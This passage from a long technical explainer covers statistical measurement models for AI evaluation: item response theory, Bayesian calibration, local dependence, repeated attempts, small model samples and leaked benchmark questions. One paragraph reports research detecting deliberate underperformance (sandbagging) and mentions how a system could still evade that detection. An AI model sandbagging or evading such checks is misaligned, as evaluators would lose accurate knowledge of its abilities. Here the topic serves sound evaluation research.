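| Partial credit | 0, 1 or 2 points from a rubric | P(at least k points) = σ(a(θ − bₖ)) |
| Continuous score | A summary's similarity to a reference text | Log odds of the score = aθ − b + noise |
| Repeated attempts | 7 successes in 10 tries | Binomial or beta-binomial distribution |
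| Preference | A voter prefers A's answer to B's | P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B) |
| Agent run | 3 of 5 checkpoints reached | Several linked pass-or-fail results |

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often add a guessing floor c, so that P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four options and c = 0.25, even a very weak system passes a quarter of the time.

The graded response model handles partial credit by giving each grade its own difficulty. If 1 point has difficulty −1 and 2 points have difficulty 1, a system with ability 0 and a = 1 has a 73% chance of at least 1 point and a 27% chance of 2, so its chance of exactly 1 point is 46%. Multiple-choice questions can produce grades too. Levy describes questions whose options correspond to ordered levels of understanding, so one wrong answer can indicate higher ability than another.

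The preference formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It has no difficulty term because both systems answer the same prompt.

### Combining the results

Suppose a system passes an exam question, earns 1 of 2 points for an essay, scores 0.7 for a summary and wins a vote against a system whose ability is known to be 0.5. The question and the summary have b = 0, the essay has the two difficulties given above, every a is 1, and the noise in the summary score has a standard deviation of 1. Four ability levels start equally likely, and the update is the same multiplication as before. The summary column gives relative likelihoods because a constant factor cancels.

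| Ability | Pass | 1 of 2 points | Summary at 0.7 | Vote won | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The middling essay grade is evidence against both very low and very high ability, whereas the pass and the vote always favour higher ability. With several abilities, a weighted sum replaces θ in each formula, and the weights can differ from task to task. Voters may reward an answer's style as well as its accuracy, so an evaluator can let votes depend on a separate ability for style. The evaluator then needs other kinds of results to determine how much of a system's success with voters is due to style.

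### Continuous scores and benchmark offsets

Earlier item response analyses of language models either accepted only pass-or-fail results or converted continuous scores into them. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as passes. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference by using the continuous-score formula in the first table. If a = 1, b = 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a system with ability 0 scores between 0.38 and 0.62 about two thirds of the time. At ability 2, the range narrows to between 0.82 and 0.92. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so they need the same kind of adjustment as perfect scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

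Liao and colleagues also divide each system's ability into two parts:

ability on a benchmark = general ability + offset for that benchmark

The model uses different formulas for pass-or-fail and continuous items, but both formulas include the same general ability. The prior favours small offsets and allows them to be correlated across benchmarks. It also fixes how much of a system's ability counts as general, which the data alone can't determine.

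The data came from 70 language models and 8,918 items in five benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and two that required summaries or translations. The researchers estimated the items' properties from 65 of the language models. After that, the prediction error for a new language model levelled off at about 50 items, or 3% of a benchmark. They also ranked the language models using random samples of 100 summarisation items. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.4 places from its full-data rank when they used average scores and 1.2 places away when they used the item response model. For the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, average scores were more accurate, with an error of 2.0 places compared with 5.4 for the item response model.

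Modelling several benchmarks or scoring methods together reduced prediction error by up to 10%. The formula allows pass-or-fail and continuous benchmarks in one analysis, but the joint experiments didn't combine the two kinds, as an evaluator with mixed results would need to do.

For 40 of the language models, Liao and colleagues compared the general ability estimated from the multiple-choice benchmarks with scores from LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The rank correlation with LMArena was 0.836 for general ability and 0.812 for the average score on a single benchmark, Ceval. With 40 models, a difference this small could be due to chance. The comparison also left out the obvious alternative, an average over all three benchmarks.

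### When several scores record the same fact

Evaluators often divide an agent's task into checkpoints. Suppose a strong agent passes each checkpoint with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2 in favor of the agent being strong. If the checkpoints were independent, five passes would take an observer from even odds to odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or a probability of 32/33 ≈ 0.97 that the agent is strong.

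Now suppose the agent found the right file at the start and everything else followed automatically. The five checkpoints then record one fact five times, so the correct odds are 2 to 1, and the probability is only 0.67.

Failures have the same problem. A failure is a third as probable for the strong agent as for the weak one (0.2 against 0.6). If an agent fails the first checkpoint and can't continue, the probability that it is strong should fall to 0.25. Counting this as five independent failures would reduce it to 0.004.

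Levy expects such local dependence to be the norm in complex simulations, where what a student does at one point depends on earlier actions. Seven of the scores that Liao and colleagues analysed could also be locally dependent, because they are different measures of the same summary or translation. Their formula includes an offset for each system on each measure, but no term for a particular summary that happened to turn out well.

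Dependent results can also be more informative together than separately. Levy gives the example of two physics questions about a car that collides with a truck. The vehicles have the same weight and speed in the first question, but in the second the truck is twice as heavy and half as fast. In both cases, the vehicles exert equal force on each other. A student who gets the first question right and then says the heavier truck exerts more force probably believes that weight determines force. The same wrong answer is harder to interpret if the student also got the first question wrong.

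### Three remedies and their costs

Educational testers can add a shared task effect, an unobserved variable for how well this examinee happens to do on this particular task. Test theorists call a group of items with such an effect a testlet. If γ is the effect, the chance of passing a checkpoint becomes

P = σ(θ − b + γ)

with the same γ for every checkpoint in the task. For a simple version, suppose half of all runs go smoothly and half don't:

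| Agent | Chance per checkpoint in a smooth run | Chance per checkpoint in a difficult run | Average | Chance of five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.445 |
| Weak | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.119 |

A pass at any single checkpoint still has a likelihood ratio of 2, but five passes together have a ratio of 3.75. The probability that the agent is strong rises to 0.79, between the two earlier answers.

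The model requires an estimate of how large such effects usually are, which takes results from many tasks. It also limits what one run can show. If θ and γ each have a variance of 1, even unlimited checkpoints in one run would determine only their sum, so the variance of θ would fall no lower than 0.5. Unlimited checkpoints in two different tasks could reduce it to 0.33.

Another remedy is a joint table, which gives the probability of every pattern of results at each ability level. It can represent any dependence, including the pattern in the physics questions. But five pass-or-fail checkpoints have 32 patterns, so the table needs 31 separate probabilities per ability level. Using arrows only from each checkpoint to the next reduces this to nine. If a failure ends the run, the model needs just five, the chance of passing each checkpoint after reaching it. Checkpoints that the agent never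 reached then add no evidence, which prevents the error with the five failures.

The evaluator can also combine the results into a single score, such as the number of checkpoints passed, and use a partial-credit formula. This is the easiest remedy, and it loses no information when the checkpoints have a fixed order and a failure ends the run, because "3 of 5" can only mean the first three. In other cases the score hides which parts went wrong. Levy points out that some simulated computer-networking tasks take students hours, so reducing each one to a single result discards much of the evidence it could provide. A combined score is therefore reasonable for ranking agents on one ability, but poor for finding out which of several abilities an agent lacks.

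### Repeated attempts at the same task

AI systems often give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators run a task several times. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, the number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They found that the binomial distribution fits agents' results badly. On most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, systems either passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

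A beta-binomial distribution allows for this by giving each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If every task had a success rate of 50%, a system would pass all ten attempts at a task 0.1% of the time. If the rates still averaged 50% but followed a beta distribution concentrated near 0 and 1 (both parameters set to 0.2), the system would pass all ten attempts 31% of the time and fail all ten equally often.

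Repeated attempts at a task are then another case of local dependence, with the task's success rate as the shared task effect. With these numbers, ten attempts at one task give about as much information about the overall success rate as 1.3 attempts at different tasks. An evaluator with money for more runs should usually spend it on new tasks. Repeats are still necessary to measure how reliably a system does a particular task.

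HiBayES is hierarchical, grouping attempts within tasks, tasks within benchmarks, and benchmarks within broader domains. Estimates for groups with little data move towards the average of similar groups. It models the log odds of success on GAIA as a sum of terms for the system, the difficulty level, the individual task and the amount of reasoning the system is allowed to do. With only the system and task terms, this would be the Rasch formula in different notation.

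In the GAIA experiment, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Both systems are old now. Luettgau and colleagues also compared statistical models and preferred the beta-binomial one that included reasoning. This comparison does not clearly show whether reasoning matters, because the model without reasoning also used a binomial distribution instead of a beta-binomial one. The direct estimates of reasoning's effect are better evidence.

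*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways to calculate uncertainty and reports that methods that ignore the grouping can make systems appear to differ when they don't. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results.

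One of the framework's rules for comparing systems is unsafe. Luettgau and colleagues propose treating two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. Suppose system A passes 700 of 1,000 tasks and system B passes 1 of 2. With a uniform prior, A's interval is about 0.67 to 0.73 and B's is 0.09 to 0.91, so they would count as equivalent under the rule even though the evaluator knows almost nothing about B. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

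Repeated attempts can also receive grades. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) treats each grade as a category and uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Suppose ten attempts at a task earn 0 points twice, 1 point three times and 2 points five times. A uniform prior adds one imaginary attempt to each category, so the expected score is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) ÷ 13 = 1.23 points, compared with a raw average of 1.30. With only pass and fail grades, this becomes the ordinary calculation for a success rate with a beta prior.

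### Traits for which more is not better

All these formulas assume that more of an ability never lowers performance. This is wrong for propensities, which are tendencies such as caution or sociability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the certain $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance of $500.

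The chance of success therefore needs a curve shaped like a hill. The paper multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

P = A × σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely between the limits b_low and b_high. The factor A makes the curve reach 1 at the midpoint, and a further adjustment makes a steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance of success stays near one half at each limit. In the example, θ is risk aversion and the limits are −3 and 1. With the standard settings, the chances of success are:

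| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

An ordinary item response model would give the systems at −5 and 3 the same low ability, although they need opposite corrections. Even with the hill-shaped curve, the evaluator can't tell them apart by one failure and needs another item with a different band. If that band were 0 to 4, the system at 3 would probably pass and the system at −5 would almost certainly fail.

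If b_high is infinite, too much of the trait is never harmful and the formula becomes the two-parameter model, so one analysis can include both abilities and propensities. A propensity doesn't always need a hill-shaped curve. Strictness about refusing requests helps on harmful prompts and hurts on harmless ones, so a rising curve for harmful prompts and a falling curve for harmless ones may be enough.

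To test the method, the researchers wrote rubrics for four propensities and had GPT-4.1 estimate each item's band. They used easy questions so that failures would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability, and prompted six families of language models to lean one way or the other. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and using both propensities and abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The prompts deliberately produced strong tendencies, so the benefit may be smaller for systems in ordinary use.

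### What evaluators need to record

None of these models can work from a table of average scores.

| Record | Why the model needs it |
|---|---|
| Result on each item | To estimate difficulties and link items to abilities |
| Prompt and settings | To know whether two systems took the same test |
| Tools and agent software | To know which combination was the examinee |
| Every attempt | To separate reliability from luck |
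| Grader and scoring rule | To separate a strict grader from a weak answer |

Incomplete records of attempts can be misleading. Suppose a developer reports that a system solved 80% of tasks in at least one of five attempts. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt is about 28%. If the system always passes or always fails each task, that rate is 80%.

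*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for this information and a public repository of results. By May 2026, the repository held results, originally in 31 formats, for 22,235 AI models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record identifies who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the system, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional file contains the prompts, answers and scores for individual items, and for agents it can include every tool call.

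Much of this information is missing from the original sources. The service or hardware platform that ran the system is unknown for 98% of the results. Even when the 31 formats are weighted equally, only 23% of entries on average include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

Such details can change a score by more than the differences evaluators want to measure. The language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Official records list zeros for another model, Pythia, on a reasoning test because its answers were blank. When Batzner and colleagues ran the test again, Pythia produced answers and earned low scores above zero. An item response model would have treated the blanks as a lack of ability.

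Scores also depend on the agent software. On a test of reproducing scientific results, replacing one agent program with another raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. The examinee in an agent evaluation is therefore the language model together with its software, and a statistical model that pools results from different software needs a term for the software.

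The model also needs a term for graders, especially when they are AI systems. Suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Systems with true accuracies of 60% and 30% would appear to score 62% and 41%, shrinking the gap between them from 30 points to 21. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from raw scores like these. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework that estimates AI graders' reliability as part of the main analysis. Evaluators need several graders, preferably including people, to mark some of the same answers so that they can separate a grader's errors from the examinee's.

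The Every Eval Ever format still only partly supports human preference votes and tests with several agents. Its file of item-level results is optional, so a benchmark can appear in the repository without the data needed to fit an item response model.

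## Where do the model's numbers come from, and are there enough AI systems to estimate them?

Before a measurement model can turn a result into evidence, it needs numbers such as how hard an item is and how often examinees who lack the required skills will pass it by luck. Even a complete record of every attempt doesn't show these. In educational testing, experts often supply the first values, which are then revised using students' answers.

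### Expert opinion as imaginary data

An expert might say that students with the right skills should solve a certain problem about 80% of the time. The prior must capture both this estimate and how firmly the expert holds it. For a probability, the usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β). Under Beta(1, 1), all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Each observed success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β.

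In the subtraction network described earlier, Mislevy and colleagues used Beta(21, 6) as the prior for the success rate of students who have all the skills an item requires. Its most probable value is 0.8. Starting from Beta(1, 1) and observing 20 successes and 5 failures would give the same distribution, so the expert's opinion counts as much as data from 25 students. For students who lack a required skill, the prior was Beta(6, 21), which has the same weight and is centred near 0.2.

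Suppose 100 students known to have the skills attempt the item, and 60 pass. The posterior is Beta(81, 46), with a mean of 0.64, so the expert's opinion still raises the estimate 4 percentage points above the observed pass rate. If 600 out of 1,000 pass, the mean is 0.605 and the prior hardly matters.

A task's features can also provide a prior for its difficulty. Mislevy and colleagues cite a study in which features such as sentence complexity and required knowledge accounted for about 65% of the variance in item difficulty on the reading section of an American teachers' examination. Predictions this accurate reduce the number of students needed to try out a new item.

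The same approach has worked poorly for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated how difficult its questions were for 1,000 language models, then tried to predict those difficulties from nine features of the text, such as the density of names. The features explained less than 4% of the variance. A neural network given the whole question and its answer options explained only 13%. MMLU is far more varied than a single reading test, which may explain much of the contrast, but an evaluator of AI systems can't count on getting good priors from the wording of the questions.

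### Markov chain Monte Carlo

In the example with 100 students, we knew who had the skills. Normally the skills and the success rates are both unknown, and the estimate of each depends on the other. Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces this hard calculation with many simple random draws. Mislevy and colleagues used a version called a Gibbs sampler, which starts from arbitrary values. It draws a set of skills for each student, based on the student's answers and the current success rates. It then treats those skills as known and draws new success rates. If 150 students currently have the skills for an item and 130 of them passed it, the new rate is drawn from Beta(151, 26). Next it draws new values for how common each skill is and repeats the cycle. The analyst discards the early cycles because they depend on the starting values. After that, the sampler draws values roughly in proportion to their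 posterior probability, so the average of the draws estimates each number and their spread shows its uncertainty.

### Calibrating the subtraction items

Mislevy and colleagues first ran the sampler on all 325 students and all 15 items. For each estimate, they calculated how many directly observed students would provide as much information as the data, not counting the prior. The number was always below 325 because each student provides information about only one of an item's two success rates, and some information is lost to uncertainty about which students have which skills.

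Some estimates depended little on the data. One of them, the probability that a student who can't subtract simple fractions can nevertheless simplify them, is still essentially an expert's guess. The experts' prior had a mean of 0.22, and the estimate was 0.21. Few students lacked the subtraction skill, so the data carried only as much weight as about 8 observations, compared with 25 for the prior. In a smaller run with 225 students and 12 items, they carried the weight of about 1.

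The smaller run imitated the launch of a new test. Mislevy and colleagues then used the other 100 students, who answered all 15 items, to calibrate the three items they had left out. One analysis used the posteriors from the 225 students as priors, so it allowed for the remaining uncertainty about the old items. The other fixed those numbers at their estimated values. The table compares the resulting success rates with those from all 325 students.

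| New item | Students | All 325 students | 100 students, old numbers uncertain | 100 students, old numbers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the skills | .91 | .89 | .89 |
| First | Without them | .20 | .27 | .27 |
| Second | With the skills | .81 | .79 | .80 |
| Second | Without them | .04 | .09 | .09 |
| Third | With the skills | .68 | .68 | .68 |
| Third | Without them | .05 | .07 | .07 |

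With 100 students, the experts' opinion has more influence. The posterior for students who lack the skills for the second item is roughly Beta(8, 79), and 6 of those 8 successes come from the prior.

Holding the old numbers fixed hardly changed the estimates, but it made them look slightly too certain. On average, it overstated the value of the data by about 3 observations out of roughly 43. Mislevy and colleagues consider this acceptable if it makes a testing programme much simpler to run.

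The shortcut is riskier when the first calibration was small. Suppose an evaluator holds the difficulties of all the old items at values 0.3 units too low. New examinees will then seem 0.3 units less able than they are, and the new items they attempt will seem 0.3 units easier than they are. Testing more examinees can't correct the error, because it affects all of them in the same direction.

### Detecting a wrong model

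The sampler produces estimates even if the model is wrong. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks in Educational Assessment* (Uglanova, 2021) reviewed 25 studies that checked Bayesian networks and found many methods but no standard procedure.

A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to simulate new sets of answers and compares them with the real ones. The analyst has to choose which feature of the answers to compare, and a poor choice can miss a serious error. Suppose two items require skills A and B, but the Q-matrix lists only A. Half the students have each skill, independently of the other. Students with both skills pass each item 90% of the time, and everyone else passes 20% of the time. If other items establish who has A, the faulty model will estimate a 55% success rate for students with A, which is the average of 90% and 20%. It then makes these predictions:

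| Feature | Faulty model | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students who pass the first item | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Students who pass the second item | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Students who pass both | 17.1% | 23.3% |

Checking the pass rates would reveal no problem, but checking pairs of items would show that 76 of 325 students passed both items when the model predicted 56, give or take about 7. The two results are related even among students with the same level of A, which is a sign that the items share another requirement.

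The error can distort a diagnosis substantially. If a student fails five such items, the correct model lowers the probability that the student has skill A from 0.50 to 0.33, because a lack of skill B could explain all five failures. The faulty model lowers it to 0.05. An analyst who doubts an entry in the Q-matrix can change it, refit the model and check whether any student's diagnosis changes.

Uglanova describes posterior predictive checks as conservative, meaning that they are more likely to miss a fault than to raise a false alarm. The model has an advantage because it is tested on the same answers used to fit it. The checks can also target a particular assumption. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers counted the students who did well on a skill but badly on its supposed prerequisite, then compared the count with simulated data. A check like this could test the subtraction network's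 rule that students must be able to separate the whole number from the fraction before they can borrow.

Other checks examine one item at a time. If students who probably have the skills do little better on an item than students who probably lack them, either the item is bad or its Q-matrix entry is wrong. Analysts can also compare predicted and actual success rates at each ability level, but one study in Uglanova's review found that comparisons based on total scores detected only extreme faults.

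Examinee fit checks test whether one person's pattern of answers is plausible. In a Rasch model, an examinee of ability 0 who attempts items with difficulties of −2 and 2 has a 0.78 probability of passing only the easy item and a 0.014 probability of passing only the hard one. Both patterns have the same total score and give the same ability estimate, but the second is 55 times less likely. That pattern might indicate cheating, carelessness or an ability missing from the model. Uglanova found that researchers had seldom studied this kind of check for Bayesian networks.

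The method can also detect AI systems that underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed language models to be extra cautious on selected safety questions, and chose a detection threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of normal systems. At that threshold, the method detected at least 80% of these cases. A system that changes its behaviour on every question can still produce a plausible pattern of answers, so detecting it requires an earlier estimate of the same system's ability.

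All these checks rely on the test's own answers, and a model can reproduce those well while measuring the wrong thing. Comparing the model's estimates with an outside measure provides a separate check. *Applying Evidence-Centered Design for the Development of Game-Based Assessments in Physics Playground* (Kim, Almond and Shute, 2016) describes a network that estimates students' understanding of physics from a computer game. When the network used only experts' numbers, its estimates correlated at about 0.1 with the students' scores on a separate physics test. After calibration, the correlation rose to about 0.36.

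Even this improvement is partly circular, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the calibration used scores from that test and an earlier one in place of the students' unobserved skills. The calibration also only brought the network closer to what a simple count of gold trophies, the game's reward for efficient solutions, had already achieved. Some players lifted the ball to its target by stacking objects under it, which took little physics, and better numbers can't fix a task that examinees can pass without the ability it is meant to test.

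### Few systems and many items

A large educational test may have thousands of examinees and a few dozen items. AI benchmarks usually have few models and many items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 language models and 5,255 items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used 102 language models for a mathematics benchmark and 103 for a test of general knowledge. Its models were all among the highest-ranked open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so they also covered a limited range of ability.

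More items make the estimate of each system's ability more precise, but the precision of an item's difficulty estimate depends on how many systems attempt it. If N systems of known ability all have the same chance P of passing an item, the standard error of its estimated Rasch difficulty is about 1/√(N × P(1 − P)).

| Number of systems | Error for an item that half of them pass | Error for an item that 5% of them pass |
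|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Halving the error takes four times as many systems. The estimates are least accurate for the hardest items, which evaluators need to compare the strongest systems.

Testing the same systems repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing new ones. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries can reduce the noise in each system's result but don't add independent examinees. If a question happens to suit most of the 100 systems in a sample, ten attempts by each will show more precisely how easy it is for those 100, but not how easy it is for other systems.

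Takayama and Shimizu instead tried to get more information from each answer. Some language models provide the probability they assign to the correct option, which is more informative than a pass or a failure. In simulations, adding systems with these probabilities improved the estimates of item properties more than adding systems with only pass-or-fail results. But when the sample already had precise probabilities, adding the noisier pass-or-fail results with equal weight could make the estimates worse.

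The simulations assumed that a system's stated probability matches its actual success rate on average, which may not be true of real systems. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, tried both probabilities and pass-or-fail scores. It predicted new results better with pass-or-fail scores, probably because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated.

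An evaluator with few systems can choose ones that span a wide range of ability, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did when it estimated item difficulties from language models. Even then, estimates from a small sample can look more stable than they are. Suppose an evaluator has 12 systems, and leaving out any one of them barely changes the difficulty estimates. In a Rasch model, when every system attempts every item, an item's difficulty estimate depends only on how many systems pass it, just as an examinee's ability estimate depends only on the total score. With 12 systems, each item gets one of only 13 possible values, and removing a system changes the count by at most one. The small changes show that no single system dominates the results, but 12 different systems might still have ranked the items differently by difficulty.

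### Simulations of AI benchmark data

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the usual methods cope with data of this shape. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks for language models, so their simulated systems had realistic abilities, which can be skewed or form separate clusters. They then generated results with three common item response models and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods:

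| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and chooses the item properties that make the results most probable |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws repeatedly from the posterior |
| Variational inference | Finds the closest match to the posterior among simpler distributions |
| Pseudo-Siamese network | Trains a neural network to estimate abilities and item properties that predict the results |

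Zhou, Huang and colleagues recently introduced the last method in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, using data from 12 systems and 11 benchmarks. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the method estimates four properties for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling on the chance of success. With 12 systems, each item has only 12 results from which to estimate these properties, or three per property, and the same results are also needed to estimate the systems' abilities.

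Across 18,000 simulated conditions, Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle such benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable estimates of item properties and unreliable rankings when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. An evaluator might therefore choose a fast method because it is the only one that finishes, and get a wrong ranking without warning.

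The unreliable rankings are the more troubling result. Jiang and colleagues show that errors in thousands of item properties don't necessarily cancel out when a model combines them into one ability estimate, even when an item response model generated the data. In Kang's simulations, described earlier, the rankings were almost perfect.

When systems cluster by ability, they leave gaps in the ability scale where item difficulty is hard to estimate. Suppose 90 systems have an ability of −1 and 10 have an ability of 2. If all the strong systems pass an item and all the weak ones fail, its difficulty could be almost anywhere between −1 and 2. No system in that range has attempted the item, so the estimate depends on the prior or the estimation method. A new system with an ability of 0.5 could then receive a poor ability estimate, even though the model fits the first 100 systems perfectly.

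Ability distributions are often far from normal in human data too. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 data sets twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one. In more than half, the two distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points in the share of people below some ability level. In nearly a fifth, the gap reached 20 points. The test's reliability usually changed little when the item estimates stayed fixed, but refitting the whole model sometimes had larger effects. Lee recommends trying a flexible distribution and reporting separately how much each important result changes. But every data set had at least 500 people, and half had more than 1,400. The shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from 100 AI systems.

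*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by estimating a separate ability parameter for each system along with the item properties. Paquin and Jain reject this approach, known as joint maximum likelihood, because each new system adds another unknown ability, so adding systems never removes the error in the item estimates.

How much this matters depends on the number of systems and items. In a Rasch model with only two items, joint estimation makes the gap between their difficulties twice as large as it should be, however many systems take them. With thousands of items, this bias almost disappears. Likewise, two systems that take thousands of items will appear twice as far apart as they really are. Xie and colleagues have 4,272 systems and 13,232 items, so neither problem should be serious for them, but the method would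 be more questionable with 12 systems.

*The Masked Advantage* also compared maximum likelihood with an advanced form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior. Maximum likelihood predicted new results as well or slightly better with much less computation, perhaps because there were too many unknown values for the sampler to explore well.

### Do the best items stay the best?

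An evaluator can check how stable item properties are without knowing their true values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their language models into two halves and fitted a two-parameter item response model to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

| Benchmark | Kept without priors on item properties | Kept with priors |
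|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The figures are averages over ten random splits. Part of the loss comes from choosing the items with the highest estimates, because some of them rank high by chance and will be closer to average in a new sample.

Small samples make this much worse. If an item happens to separate the stronger systems from the weaker ones perfectly, a steeper curve always fits the results better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If every system passes an item, or every system fails it, its estimated difficulty is also unbounded. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prevented this with a prior that makes extreme discriminations unlikely and another that restrains the item's intercept. The priors corrected the extreme estimates and left most of the others almost unchanged.

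The difference matters when evaluators use discrimination to select items for a short test. An item's information about ability, which determines how much it narrows the estimate, rises with the square of its discrimination. An item that has 28% of its estimated discrimination provides about 8% of the expected information, and one that has 68% provides about 46%. Without priors, an evaluator who picked the items that looked best would therefore be far too confident in the resulting scores.

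*Laplace-PSN-IRT* addresses the same problem by averaging an item's information over the uncertainty in its difficulty instead of using a single best estimate. With 100 or more items, tests chosen this way reproduced the full benchmark's ability ranking better than tests chosen from single estimates.

### Fine-tuned relatives

Most of the thousands of language models on public leaderboards are the near-copies described earlier, which people make by training an open-weight model a little further (fine-tuning) or merging it with another. Leaderboards therefore do less to solve the shortage of examinees than their size suggests. Of the 4,272 language models that Xie and colleagues analysed, only about 2% came from the official accounts of major developers. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 entries contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of family and size.

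AI systems built from the same base model tend to pass and fail the same items for the same reasons. If the base model never learned a certain fact, they will probably all miss questions that depend on it. The item response model assumes that different systems' results on an item are independent, given the systems' abilities and the item's properties. It therefore counts a failure shared by 20 related systems as 20 separate pieces of evidence that the item is hard.

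A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. If N systems belong to families of m members, and relatives' results on an item have a correlation of ρ after allowing for ability, they are worth about N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent systems. For 1,000 systems in 50 families of 20:

| Correlation between relatives | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
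| 0.1 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 55 |

Paquin and Jain consider the duplication harmless for item properties when there are 1,000 models, though not for statistics that count models. They calibrated MMLU separately on two random groups of 500 models, and the item difficulties from the two groups had a correlation of 0.992. But a random split puts members of the same families in both groups, so it can't show how the difficulties would change for a new family. The same reservation applies to the 68% and 76% that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. A stricter test would keep all of a family's models in the same group, or calibrate the items without one family and then predict that family's results.

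Keeping only one model from each family would waste information, because fine-tuning changes some abilities. An evaluator can instead add a family effect for each item, like the shared task effect for an agent's checkpoints. Estimating that effect still requires many different families, however many models each one contains.

### When some systems have seen the questions

A leaked question becomes easier for the systems that saw it in training but not for the others, so no single difficulty estimate is right for both groups.

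Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 for systems that have never seen it and −2 for those that have. With a discrimination of 1, a weak system with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance of passing and a strong one with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, if neither has seen the item. If only the strong systems have seen it, their chance rises to 95%. A model that ignores the leak would fit both success rates with a difficulty of −0.2 and a discrimination of 2.5. The leaked item would then look like an unusually good measure of ability and receive more weight than the clean ones.

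A simple average would also raise the scores of systems that had seen the question, but it would not give the question more weight. Selecting items by their estimated discrimination would make the problem worse, because it would favour leaked questions.

Test developers check for differential item functioning, which means that an item behaves differently across groups. They compare examinees from different groups who have similar total scores. If one group passes an item much more often, it may have had an advantage that the test was not meant to measure. Paquin and Jain apply this check to families of language models. It works when a few items have leaked, but not when a family was trained on the whole benchmark, because the family's total score is then inflated too and the check compares it with more able systems. Examinee fit has the same weakness, since a system that has memorised every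 item looks like a very able one.

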